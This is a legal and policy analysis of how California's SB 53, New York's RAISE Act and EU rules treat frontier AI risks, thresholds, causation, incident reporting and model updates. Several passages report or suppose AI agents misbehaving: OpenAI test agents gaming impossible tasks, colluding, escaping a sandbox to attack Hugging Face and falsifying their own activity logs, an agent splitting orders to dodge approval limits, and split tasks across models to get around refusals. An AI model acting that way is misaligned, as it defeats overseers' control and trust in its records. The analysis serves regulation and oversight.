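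### California's yearly review

By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must review SB 53's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It must recommend changes if, for example, "frontier model" no longer describes models at the frontier of AI development. SB 53 does not require it to review the definition of "artificial intelligence model", so it need not address the confusion between models and systems.

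When SB 53 passed, the law firm Orrick expected the threshold to become too broad, because more models would cross 10^26 as computing improved and the law might then cover developers it was not meant for. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) presents the yearly review as the remedy. Kaplan's statement suggests the threshold is also becoming too narrow, because better training methods now produce leading models with less compute. Both can happen at once if some companies train less efficiently than others.

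The simplest remedy would be to lower the threshold, though a lower one would also become outdated if training methods kept improving. A threshold of 10^25 has come up in the debate over federal legislation, and Sacks objects that it would impose costs on smaller developers. If Congress adopted a definition, the department would have to align its recommendations with that definition as far as SB 53's purposes allowed.

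The department could also recommend a different measure. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that companies base voluntary limits partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. This measure would reflect improvements in pretraining methods, which a count of operations misses. But Kaplan points out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. In the earlier example, the 3 × 10^25 operations that took the model over the threshold would leave its loss unchanged. He also argues that developers could easily game the measure.

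The department can only recommend changes, which the legislature would have to pass into law. A draft from July 2025 would have let the Attorney General update the definition of a large developer by regulation. California's laws ordinarily take effect the following January, as Moses notes, so even if the legislature acted on the first review in 2027, a new threshold would probably not apply until 2028 unless it passed as an urgent measure. New York's office must start publishing yearly reports in January 2028, including any changes it recommends to the act.

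As of 5 December 2026, there was no public sign that California's department had delivered its first recommendations. A separate body, the state's Government Operations Agency, published broader proposals on 18 November in response to an executive order from Newsom. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) calls for baseline safety standards that "all AI companies must follow" and for independent testing during training, development and deployment. Under the proposals, the state could also order emergency shutdowns and limit the use of AI to design its own successors.

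The legislature could apply the standards to every AI company, which would make the threshold of 10^26 matter much less, or it could keep the threshold and apply the standards only to frontier developers. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, lists this among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

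## What must US developers assess beyond the model itself?

SB 53 and the RAISE Act require large frontier developers to publish a framework covering ten subjects. The list does not mention how other companies build the model into their systems or how the model interacts with other models. A developer may still have to consider these matters to some extent, especially when it uses a model internally. But it largely decides how far to go, and the state can then hold it to what it promised.

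### The ten subjects of a framework

Both statutes define a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". AGORA's copy of the California act and the New York bill published by the State Senate list the same ten subjects in the same order.

| The framework must cover | Closest link to systems or other models |
|---|---|
| 1. Standards and industry-consensus best practices | These could include a practice of testing models with tools |
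| 2. Thresholds for judging whether a model has dangerous capabilities | Tools can affect what a model is able to do |
| 3. Safeguards based on those assessments | Safeguards could restrict tools |
| 4. Review before deployment or extensive internal use | Deployment includes release for combination with other software |
| 5. Use of third parties to assess risks and safeguards | Outside testers could examine a complete agent |
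| 6. Updates to the framework, and when a modified model needs a new report | The developer sets the criteria |
| 7. Security of unreleased model weights | None |
| 8. Identifying and responding to critical safety incidents | An incident could happen inside a customer's product |
| 9. Internal governance | None |
| 10. Risks from internal use, including a model getting around oversight | Oversight is part of the system around the model |

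A language model can't move money unless it has tools, such as those in a purchasing agent. The catastrophes covered by both SB 53 and the RAISE Act include a model stealing more than $1 billion without meaningful human oversight. To find out whether its model could do this, a developer would need to test it with something like a payment tool. Neither act expressly requires such a test, but signatories of the EU Code must test with tools that match those they expect customers to use.

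The first subject might bring in the Code's approach indirectly. Several large American developers have signed the Code, so a regulator could argue that testing with realistic tools is now an "industry-consensus" best practice. The developer could reply that it only has to describe how it incorporates such practices, and that its approach is to adopt the ones it finds useful. The regulator's argument is weaker for interaction between models, because the Code does not firmly require developers to test it.

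The definition of catastrophic risk gives a better reason to consider tools. It excludes harm from a frontier model combined with other software only if the model did not materially contribute to the harm, which implies that the risk counts if the model did. A framework that ignored every such combination would therefore omit some of the risks it is supposed to manage. Courts must also construe California's act "liberally" to achieve its purposes, but the New York bill has no such instruction.

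On the other hand, both legislatures wrote a detailed list and included internal use, so they could easily have added integration if they had wanted it. Even a broad reading would not cover the steel market from the earlier example, because agents that jointly push up prices are not helping anyone build a weapon or escaping control, and price-fixing is not among the crimes the definition names.

### Releasing a model for others to build on

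Opening the interface to the software firm counts as deployment, so the developer must publish a transparency report by then. Its framework must also describe how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy. But the developer doesn't have to ask what the software firm plans to build, or assess that product separately.

Under the acts, giving a model to an outside company for "the primary purpose of developing or evaluating" it does not count as deployment. The developer could therefore let the software firm connect an unreleased model to a supplier database and some imitation suppliers, and learn how the complete agent behaves before it has to publish anything, though the acts do not require it to do so.

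Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act ties a developer's risk assessments to the intended uses stated in its transparency report. Listing "running autonomous agents" as an intended use, for example, would not oblige the developer to test any agents. Under the EU's rules for AI systems, by contrast, the intended use largely determines the provider's duties.

A developer's statements about its testing can still have legal consequences. Both acts prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a frontier model or about how the developer manages that risk. Suppose the report said that the developer had assessed the risks "across all intended uses", which included agents, when it had only tested a chatbot. The attorney general could argue that the statement was misleading. The developer would have a defence if it had made the statement in good faith and the statement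 was reasonable in the circumstances.

A large developer's report must also summarise its risk assessments, their results and the involvement of outside evaluators. The acts don't specify whether the summary must mention the tools used in tests. A developer may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It would likely redact details of how a group of agents broke into a network, for example. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years.

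### Internal use

The two acts come closest to requiring developers to assess a system when they address internal use. The "oversight mechanisms" that a model might circumvent could include spending limits, activity logs, monitoring software or a sealed test environment. These are not part of the trained model, so the developer has to examine the setting in which the model runs.

Suppose the developer uses its own purchasing agent to buy office equipment, and a manager must approve any order above $100,000. To avoid needing approval for a $180,000 order, the agent splits it into two orders of $90,000. A test of one agent with the approval rule in place could reveal this. But two agents might also split the order between them, and the developer would probably discover that only by testing them together. The acts refer to "a frontier model" circumventing oversight. That wording could cover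 a group of agents, but it doesn't clearly require developers to test agents together.

*New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) argues for watching internal use because laboratories often run more advanced models internally than they sell, sometimes with fewer safeguards. In the attack on Hugging Face, for example, most of the agents were copies of an unreleased OpenAI research model, and OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally block dangerous cyber activity so that it could measure the model's abilities. Because the agents worked together, assessing each one alone would probably have underestimated the danger.

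It is less clear that the rules on internal use apply to such a test. Neither act defines "internal use", and the definition of catastrophic risk lists "development, storage, use, or deployment" as separate activities. A developer could therefore argue that evaluating an unfinished model is development, not use. A regulator could answer that a company running hundreds of agents on its own computers is using them in the ordinary sense. The framework should address catastrophic risks from development either way, so the dispute matters mainly for the tenth subject and for the summaries developers send to the state.

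Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, large developers must send a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. In California the developer can choose the alternative schedule and inform the Office of Emergency Services in writing, while in New York the new oversight office must agree to it. In both states, a developer that made no such assessment during a quarter might have nothing to send, but its framework must still explain how it assesses these risks.

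The summaries are exempt from public-records laws, so outsiders can't use those laws to find out whether a company tests its agents in groups. New York's office may share them with other government bodies. California's provision on sharing covers incident reports and whistleblowers' reports but doesn't mention these summaries. Narayan proposes that states exchange confidential AI safety reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. An official with summaries from several companies could compare their methods and might notice a shared weakness. Each summary would still cover only one company's use of its own models.

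Neither act has an equivalent of the tenth subject for customers' use of a model. When the software firm runs the purchasing agent, the firm sets the spending limits, and the developer has no express duty to assess whether its model can get around them. The developer's duty to examine a purchasing agent is clearer when the agent is used in its own offices than when it is used in thousands of factories.

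### How a promise becomes enforceable

A large frontier developer must comply with its own framework, so the attorney general can seek a penalty if the developer breaks a promise in that framework, even one that no other rule required.

Suppose two large developers have similar models but make different promises in their frameworks. Northern AI promises to test every frontier model with a payment tool and in groups of 100 agents, while Southern AI promises to assess dangerous capabilities "using appropriate methods". If both release a model after testing it alone and without tools, Northern AI has broken its framework and could face a penalty. Southern AI probably hasn't broken its own, unless the state can show that its methods were clearly inappropriate.

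Southern AI's framework would be easier to challenge in New York. California requires a framework to describe how the developer "approaches" each subject, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each one. New York's attorney general could argue that "appropriate methods" is not a detailed description, so the company has failed to publish a compliant framework. But Southern AI could fix this by writing, in detail, that it tests its models one at a time and without tools. Its customers would then know about the limitation, which might embarrass the company, but no express rule would require it to test differently.

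Northern AI could also withdraw its promise by changing its framework. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Neither act requires the state to approve the change or forbids a developer from weakening its framework. The acts also leave unclear which version binds the developer after it makes a change but before it publishes the new version.

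The penalties are small relative to these companies' revenue. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any large frontier developer, and New York's maximum of $3 million for a repeated violation is less than 0.6%. The total could be higher if a court counted every untested model, or every omitted test, as a separate violation, but neither act specifies how to count violations.

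This arrangement gives cautious lawyers a reason to advise developers against making specific promises. The American Enterprise Institute nonetheless defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Testing methods change quickly, and a statute that required tests with groups of 100 agents might soon look arbitrary. Publication also lets customers, journalists and rival companies compare frameworks, which puts pressure on developers. However, that pressure works best when readers know what is missing, and a reader of a framework organised around the ten subjects might not notice that it never mentions other companies' agents.

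*Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes an emerging consensus on requiring developers to implement and publish safety frameworks. Its examples include SB 53, the RAISE Act and measures from Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts. If other legislatures copy the ten subjects without adding to them, they too will leave integration and interaction to the developers' discretion.

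### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*). The case concerns how agents behave in groups. It may not test the duty to comply with a framework, because the caption of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites California's unfair competition and nuisance laws, not SB 53.

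According to the complaint, the attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face told the company. OpenAI had allegedly missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped their test environment. The complaint also alleges that a swarm of experimental agents later gained administrator-level access to critical OpenAI systems, and that the company has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

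One allegation resembles a claim that OpenAI breached its SB 53 framework. The state says that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" while assuring the public that it tested models in secure environments with robust monitoring. To win a penalty under SB 53 on that basis, the state would have to show that OpenAI violated the framework itself, which might not include those internal policies. A breach of SB 53 could in principle also support a claim under California's unfair-competition law, which covers unlawful business practices generally.

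The nuisance claim doesn't depend on a framework. SB 53's duties add to those under other laws. A developer that never promised to test groups of agents may therefore comply with SB 53 and still be liable if those agents harm the public. But such a nuisance case comes after the damage, whereas a framework is meant to make the developer look for the danger beforehand.

### What New York's regulator could add

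New York's Department of Financial Services could fill part of the gap through regulation. The amended RAISE Act gives the department "broad rulemaking and enforcement authority", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), but the department's enforcement power is narrower than that phrase suggests. Its oversight office can impose penalties over disclosure statements and unpaid fees, while the attorney general brings the cases about frameworks, reports and incidents. Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026, EconoTimes reported.

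The office may adopt rules "to implement" the act. It could use them to clarify what describing something "in detail" requires, for instance by making each framework state which tools the developer uses in its tests. Such a rule would be in keeping with Governor Hochul's complaint that the original bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity".

The office may also consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" if it decides that they would promote safety and transparency. The act's examples include providing information after a critical safety incident and sending frameworks to the office. The office could probably use this power to require developers to report the largest number of agents they had tested together and whether any of those agents ran on another company's model. Developers that had tested only single agents running on their own models might then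 decide to do more testing, even though they would be required only to report.

A rule that directly required tests of interacting agents would be harder to defend, because the additional requirements concern information and the act doesn't prescribe any particular test. The office could argue that such a rule implements a developer's duty to explain how it assesses dangerous capabilities, but a developer could reply that having to explain its tests doesn't oblige it to run new ones.

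As of early December 2026, there was no public sign that the office had proposed either kind of rule. Its known activity mostly concerned registration and staffing. In September, Marc Gilman, a former head of compliance at an AI security company, became its deputy director and first full-time employee. Spangler reported that when Hochul announced the appointment, she said the state could also investigate safeguards such as a "kill switch" for AI. A kill switch is a technical safeguard rather than information, so the office would probably need a new law to require one.

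## When can a catastrophe be traced to one frontier model?

California and New York require large developers to have frameworks for managing "catastrophic risks", so the dangers developers must look for depend on how that term is defined. The definition centres on one frontier model and a single incident, so it less easily covers harm that involves several models or builds up through many small losses.

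Neither SB 53 nor the amended RAISE Act makes a developer compensate the victims of a catastrophe, so victims have to rely on other law, mainly tort law (the law of civil wrongs). Under the two acts, causation matters beforehand, when a developer decides what its framework should cover, and afterwards, when it decides whether it has an incident to report.

### The elements of catastrophic risk

In AGORA's copy of SB 53, a catastrophic risk has six elements:

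1. It comes from a frontier developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model.
2. It is foreseeable and material.
3. The developer's activity would "materially contribute" to the harm.
4. The harm would be death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property.
5. The harm would arise from "a single incident".
6. That incident would involve "a frontier model doing any of the following": giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

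Under the sixth element, a model's help with a weapon counts even if a terrorist makes every decision, but a cyberattack counts only if no human meaningfully oversees it. If a gang closely supervised a model while it hacked banks, the attack would probably fall outside the definition.

The definition also excludes harm from a frontier model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. The third element already requires a material contribution from the developer's activity, and the exclusion adds a separate test for the model itself. Suppose an ordinary bug in the purchasing agent's payment software destroys $2 billion of customers' money. Deploying the model arguably contributed to the loss, since the agent could not have existed without it. But the exclusion applies because the model itself did nothing to cause the loss.

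### New York's two definitions

The amended RAISE Act repeats California's definition almost word for word. The bill published by the New York State Senate adds that a large developer may argue that "another person, entity, or factor" is responsible for an alleged harm. That argument could still fail, because several parties can be responsible for the same harm.

The version that Hochul signed in December 2025 used a different term, "critical harm".

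| | SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | RAISE Act of December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths or serious injuries | More than 50 | 100 or more |
| Loss | More than $1 billion | At least $1 billion |
| Causal link | "Materially contribute" | "Caused or materially enabled" |
| Single incident | Required | Not required |
| Autonomous crimes | By a frontier model | By any AI model, if the developer's frontier model caused or materially enabled the harm |
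| Harm by an intervening human | No special rule | Counted only under three conditions |

The three conditions were that the developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm, that the human's action was a reasonably foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and that better design, security or safety procedures could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. A developer whose model had helped a terrorist could therefore have argued that no reasonable safeguard would have stopped him. Under the current text, that argument would not exclude the risk from the definition.

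### What "materially contribute" probably means

Neither act defines the phrase, which is well known in English and Scottish law from *Bonnington Castings v Wardlaw* (1956). In that case, a steelworker fell ill after breathing dust from two sources in a foundry, and his employer was at fault for only one of them. The House of Lords held the employer liable because dust from that source had contributed more than negligibly to the disease. The decision does not bind American courts, but their own tort law leads to similar results.

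Tort lawyers usually start with the "but-for" test in section 26 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of US law. Under this test, conduct is a cause of harm if the harm would not have happened without it. A model's advice is therefore a but-for cause of deaths from a weapon if the group that built the weapon could not have done so without the advice, but not if the group would have succeeded just as soon anyway.

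California courts use a "substantial factor" test for causation, which the state's Supreme Court endorsed for jury instructions in *Mitchell v. Gonzales* (1991). Under the standard instruction, the factor must be more than remote or trivial but need not be the only cause. In *Rutherford v. Owens-Illinois* (1997), an asbestos case, the court required only a contribution that was more than "negligible or theoretical". The court explained in *Viner v. Sweet* (2003) that the test usually produces the same result as the but-for test.

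The two tests give different results when each of several causes would have been enough on its own. If two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone, neither is a but-for cause. Courts have nonetheless held people responsible for such fires, notably in *Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway* (Minnesota, 1920). Section 27 of the *Restatement* treats each fire as a cause.

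The commentary on that section extends the idea to causes that are insufficient alone. In one of its illustrations, three people lean on a parked car, which rolls off a mountain. Any two of them could have moved it, so no one person was necessary, but all three count as causes. The same reasoning would apply if three models each disabled one of a power station's safety systems and the loss of any two would cause an explosion. Section 36 excludes trivial contributions.

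A court could borrow these rules to interpret "materially contribute", but it would have to adapt them, because a tort case concerns one past event and a framework covers many possible future ones. A developer therefore has to assess whether its model's contribution would be material in the scenarios it can reasonably foresee.

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit for damages on the ground that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or argue that others were at fault.

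### Five test cases

The table gives the likely answers under SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, assuming that the harm is large enough and the risk is foreseeable.

| Case | Catastrophic risk? | Deciding point |
|---|---|---|
| One model gives expert help with a weapon | Yes | The listed conduct includes such help |
| Two developers' models each supply half of the help | Yes if each half is expert-level; otherwise arguable | Whether "a frontier model" can mean two |
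| Many copies of one model attack together | Yes | Copies of a model are the same model |
| Thousands of small frauds total over $1 billion | Probably not, unless closely connected | "A single incident" |
| A frontier model directs models below the threshold | Probably | Whether directing an attack counts as "engaging in" it |

**One model helps with a weapon.** The developer's main defense is that the definition excludes information that the public could already get, in much the same form, from "a source other than a foundation model". A developer can cite a published textbook, but not a rival's chatbot that would have given the same answer. Without this limit, two developers with equally dangerous models could each have cited the other's model as a defense.

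**Two models each supply half of the help.** If the group needed both halves, each model's help is a but-for cause of the harm, so material contribution is fairly easy to establish. The sixth element is harder to establish because someone might divide the work into questions so ordinary that neither model gives expert-level help, even though the combined answers amount to it.

California's Business and Professions Code, which contains SB 53, provides that the singular includes the plural, and New York's General Construction Law has a similar rule. A regulator could therefore read "a frontier model" as "frontier models" and consider the combined help from several models. The developers could reply that context can override the general rule, and that the definition begins with one developer's activity and one model.

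Developers would find it harder to argue that such a combination of models is unforeseeable. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024), Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt split harmful tasks between a capable model that refuses dangerous requests and a weaker one that does not. Together the models completed tasks that neither would reliably do alone. Even if the law covers both halves of such a task, each developer sees only its own half, so neither may ever discover that it has an incident to report.

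**Copies of one model attack together.** Suppose 1,000 copies of a model, acting without oversight, each steal $1.5 million in a coordinated attack. The copies have the same parameters and training, so they are one frontier model, and their thefts total $1.5 billion. No one has to show that any particular copy made a material contribution. If the copies came from two of the developer's models, the regulator might again need the rule that the singular includes the plural.

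**Thousands of small frauds.** AI purchasing agents at many manufacturers could, without any human knowing, falsely tell suppliers that goods arrived damaged and obtain 25,000 refunds of $50,000 each, or $1.25 billion. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both expressly mention theft by false pretence. Whether the definition covers these frauds depends on whether they are a single incident, a term that neither act defines.

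Other areas of law suggest how a court might decide whether to count related events as one or several. In *Appalachian Insurance v. General Electric* (2007), New York's highest court treated thousands of asbestos claims as separate "occurrences" under an insurance policy, after considering how close the events were in time and place and whether they belonged to the same chain of causes. In *People v. Bailey* (1961), California's Supreme Court combined a series of fraudulently obtained welfare payments into a single theft because they followed one plan. But in *People v. Whitmer* (2014), it held that separate thefts can be separate crimes even within one scheme.

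These cases suggest that 25,000 frauds over two years, by agents that each discovered the method independently, would not be a single incident. The state would have a better argument that they were one if every copy had learned the method from an update and used it in the same weekend. The December version of the RAISE Act did not require a single incident, so this question would not have arisen under it.

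**A frontier model directs smaller ones.** A frontier model might plan a cyberattack and give each step to a smaller model trained with too little compute to be covered. The smaller models are "other software", but the exclusion doesn't apply because the frontier model materially contributed to the attack. A person who directs others to commit a theft is generally guilty of theft too, which supports treating the direction of an attack as part of the attack.

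The argument weakens as the frontier model does less. If a small model planned the attack and used the frontier model only to tidy up some code, it would be hard to say that the frontier model engaged in a cyberattack. If all the attacking models were below the threshold, there would be no catastrophic risk under either act, even if a frontier model had helped to train them.

### Four kinds of reportable incident

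Both acts define a "critical safety incident" as any one of the following:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

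The fourth kind requires no actual harm, but it excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it. One death is enough for the first and third kinds, but financial loss alone is not. If a thief used stolen weights to take $900 million, that would be a reportable incident of the first kind only if someone was hurt.

### The Hugging Face break-in

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is a hard case for these categories. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstruct it from records OpenAI gave them. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, running on several models, in a test of their ability to exploit software flaws. Some tasks were accidentally impossible, and agents assigned to them looked for ways to cheat, found one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. One agent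 became a coordinator and, while it was active, handed out about a tenth of all the assignments on the message board. The attack grew out of this joint effort and seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the test was scored.

The incident was not reportable under the first three definitions, because nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion. In July, before the investigators had published anything, Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined the fourth definition, which covers deception, in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. They thought the evaluation exception probably did not apply, since OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not deception. They were less sure that the agents had deceived OpenAI, because public accounts did not show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.

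Wijk and colleagues' findings make the deception easier to establish. Agents extensively researched how to alter the records of their own activity, and the investigators found small, successful falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI could reply that the agents wanted to fool an automated scorer, which is not one of its "controls or monitoring". The state could answer that a developer also needs accurate records to monitor its agents.

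Whether the incident demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk" is harder to decide, partly because the acts don't specify what the risk must have increased from. Arnold and Llerena considered the limited damage far from the mass harm that the statutes describe. But Wijk and colleagues found that the agents reached milestones together that they could not have reached alone, and the acts list a large cyberattack without human oversight as a catastrophe. After this investigation, the case for a mandatory report is stronger than it was in July, but it still isn't clear.

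California officials decided that the law did not require a report. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, 16 days before the investigators published their findings, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The site says that SB 53 covers incidents outside an evaluation, but the law's exception for evaluations is narrower than this implies.

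Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Mission Local that he believes SB 1047 would have covered the attack. The bill's text gives him some support. An incident could qualify if a model acted autonomously, without a user's request, and this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. The state would not have had to prove deception. The December version of the RAISE Act had a similar rule, which the March amendment removed.

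Arnold and Llerena recommend that reporting depend on how much the government would learn from an event, so that an unexpected capability or a security failure could be reportable before anyone is hurt. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that OpenAI also wants a stronger SB 53, which would require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for incidents such as breaking into computer systems. One expert told him that this requirement might also burden OpenAI's smaller competitors.

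Tracing the attack to particular models was difficult even with the developer's help. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts, which were so long that reading them required heavy use of AI agents. The attack involved at least two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one. SB 53 would not have required an incident report to name either model.

### California's suit against OpenAI

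California's November 2026 suit does not need to trace the attack to one model. It relies on the state's unfair-competition law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and on its public-nuisance law, which protects rights that the community shares. The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

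The state blames the attack on OpenAI's decisions. According to the complaint, as quoted in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026), the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous, using a flawed environment and without proper oversight. On this theory, it matters little which model led the attack or how much each agent contributed. The state also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public by disclosing only 27 of the more than 80 losses of control that it admitted to investigators.

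OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, responded that the suit appears to single out the company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). If he is right that the problem is common, that might help OpenAI argue that its practices were reasonable, but it might also make the danger look more foreseeable.

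In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeal court upheld the liability of three companies under nuisance law for promoting lead paint for use inside homes, although the local governments that sued had not shown whose paint was in which house. Each company's promotion only had to be a substantial factor in creating the nuisance. A state could use similar reasoning against several AI developers whose models had together created a public danger, but it would have to persuade a court that the reasoning applies to software as well as paint.

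The state wants court orders that would change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of any profits from them, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. Penalties for 400 violations would match the $1 million maximum for one violation of SB 53. That number may be easier to reach than it sounds, because in *People v. Superior Court (Jayhill)* (1973) California's Supreme Court counted one violation for each person who received the false statements.

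### Serious incidents in the EU

The EU requires reports of much smaller harms and accepts a looser causal link. Article 3(49) of the AI Act defines a serious incident as one that "directly or indirectly" leads to a person's death or serious harm to their health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. One death is enough, and the definition does not list specific things the AI must have done.

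That definition refers to an incident or malfunction of an AI *system*, but Article 55 also requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents. The Code of Practice connects the two by requiring signatories to report if their *model's* involvement led to the harm, directly or indirectly, or if they suspect with reasonable likelihood that it did. Their first report is due within two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other serious harm. These periods begin when the provider learns that its model was involved.

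If two developers' models each supplied half of the help with a weapon and one person died, each developer would have to report once it knew of its model's part. The provider of a model that directed smaller ones would also have to report. It is less clear whether the small frauds would have to be reported. The Act does not require $1 billion in losses from a single incident, but a $50,000 loss may not count as "serious" harm to property, and it is unclear whether a provider must add the losses together.

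The July attack fits the Code's five-day category for cybersecurity breaches fairly well. A provider could still object that a break-in with little lasting damage is not one of the outcomes in Article 3(49), or that the Act exempts testing before release.

Under the European Commission's 2025 draft guidance on serious incidents involving high-risk systems, an AI system indirectly leads to harm if it misreads a medical scan and a doctor relies on that reading and harms the patient. By the same reasoning, an AI purchasing agent that wrongly cancelled a waterworks' chlorine order could indirectly cause the illnesses that followed. In the EU, the model's provider might have to report the incident after one death. Cancelling an order is not a kind of conduct listed in SB 53 or the RAISE Act, so neither would require the provider to report the incident even after 60 deaths, unless the agent had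 also escaped its developer's or user's control.

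## When does an updated model count as a new one?

Developers usually keep changing a model after releasing it. The company whose model runs the purchasing agent might train it further on negotiation in March, give it more computing time per answer in June, and connect it to a payment tool in September. In the EU, the updated versions would normally all count as the same model, but the provider might have to assess its risks again after each change. California and New York require a new transparency report for a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model, and largely leave developers to explain what that means.

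### The same-model rule

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with its "large pre-training run", the main training run, which uses a large amount of data to build the model's general capabilities. Anything the provider, or others acting on its behalf, then does to the model is part of the same model's lifecycle, whether before or after release.

The Commission chose this broad meaning because developers build models in overlapping steps, so it is hard to tell where one model ends and the next begins. For example, they may merge the weights of two versions, or store the parameters less precisely so that the model runs on cheaper chips (quantisation). A large pretraining run is easier to identify because companies plan it well in advance. Product names are a much less reliable guide, because a company can sell several generations of one pretrained model under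 different numbers, or train a new model from scratch and keep the old name.

Under this rule, training after release adds to a model's compute total. If a provider releases a model trained with 8 × 10^24 operations and later adds 3 × 10^24 operations of reinforcement learning, the total rises to 1.1 × 10^25, and the Act presumes that the model belongs in the systemic-risk class. The guidelines therefore tell providers to monitor compute throughout the lifecycle. A provider might object that Recital 111 refers to activities that enhance a model "prior to deployment". The Commission could answer that the provider deploys each new version, so all training before that version's deployment counts.

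It is harder to tell whether a distilled model counts as a new one. If a provider trains a small student model on a large parent's answers, the student may have had a large pretraining run of its own, which would make it a separate model. But the Commission lists distillation among the techniques that make it hard to separate one model from another, and its rules on compute allow for a parent that "coincides with the concerned model". If the student belonged to its parent's lifecycle, it would share the parent's classification, even if its own training took very little compute.

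### One model, many versions

The Code of Practice defines "model" flexibly to deal with this variety. The glossary of its Safety and Security chapter (Samwald et al.) defines a "model" as a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk. One model may have many versions, which can differ in their fine-tuning, tools or safeguards, and the context determines which versions the word covers.

In risk assessment, "model" covers all the versions that together account for the systemic risk. These include the most advanced versions, the same versions with few or no safeguards, and any version in wide use. A provider that sells a version with safeguards to the public and keeps an unrestricted one for its own researchers must therefore assess both. When a provider compares models, however, "model" means a single version.

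Two versions can thus have identical parameters and differ only in their tools. The definition that Sun and colleagues proposed would exclude the payment tool from the model. The Code does not treat the tool as part of the model either, but the provider must still consider the version that has it.

### When the same model needs a new assessment

Even if an update doesn't create a new model, the Code requires signatories to keep assessing the existing one. Under Measure 1.2, they run lighter evaluations, such as automated tests, throughout the model's lifecycle. They choose the trigger points, which may depend on time, training compute, the stage of development, or who has access.

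Measure 7.6 is more demanding. A provider's Model Report must justify its conclusion that the model's systemic risks are acceptable. The provider must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" this justification. The measure gives five examples:

- a condition has arisen that the provider had listed as one that would defeat the justification
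- the model's capabilities, propensities or affordances have changed materially, for instance through further training, additional tools or more computing power when it runs
- people use the model, or build it into systems, in materially different ways
- a serious incident or near miss has involved this model or a similar one
- better evaluation methods or other developments suggest that the earlier assessment was materially inaccurate.

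In each case the provider must also repeat the full risk assessment, although it can reuse parts that are still appropriate. If it deliberately changed the model, it must finish the assessment and the report before making the change available on the market. Otherwise it has a "reasonable time" after learning of the problem. It normally gives the AI Office the new report within five business days of completing it, and does not need the office's approval.

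The March, June and September updates all match the second example, so each could require a full assessment, depending on whether the change is material. The Code does not define "material", but it treats a material change in capabilities as grounds for doubting a provider's justification. It would therefore be hard for a provider to argue that extra training could never undermine its justification, even if it said its filters would block dangerous answers however capable the model became.

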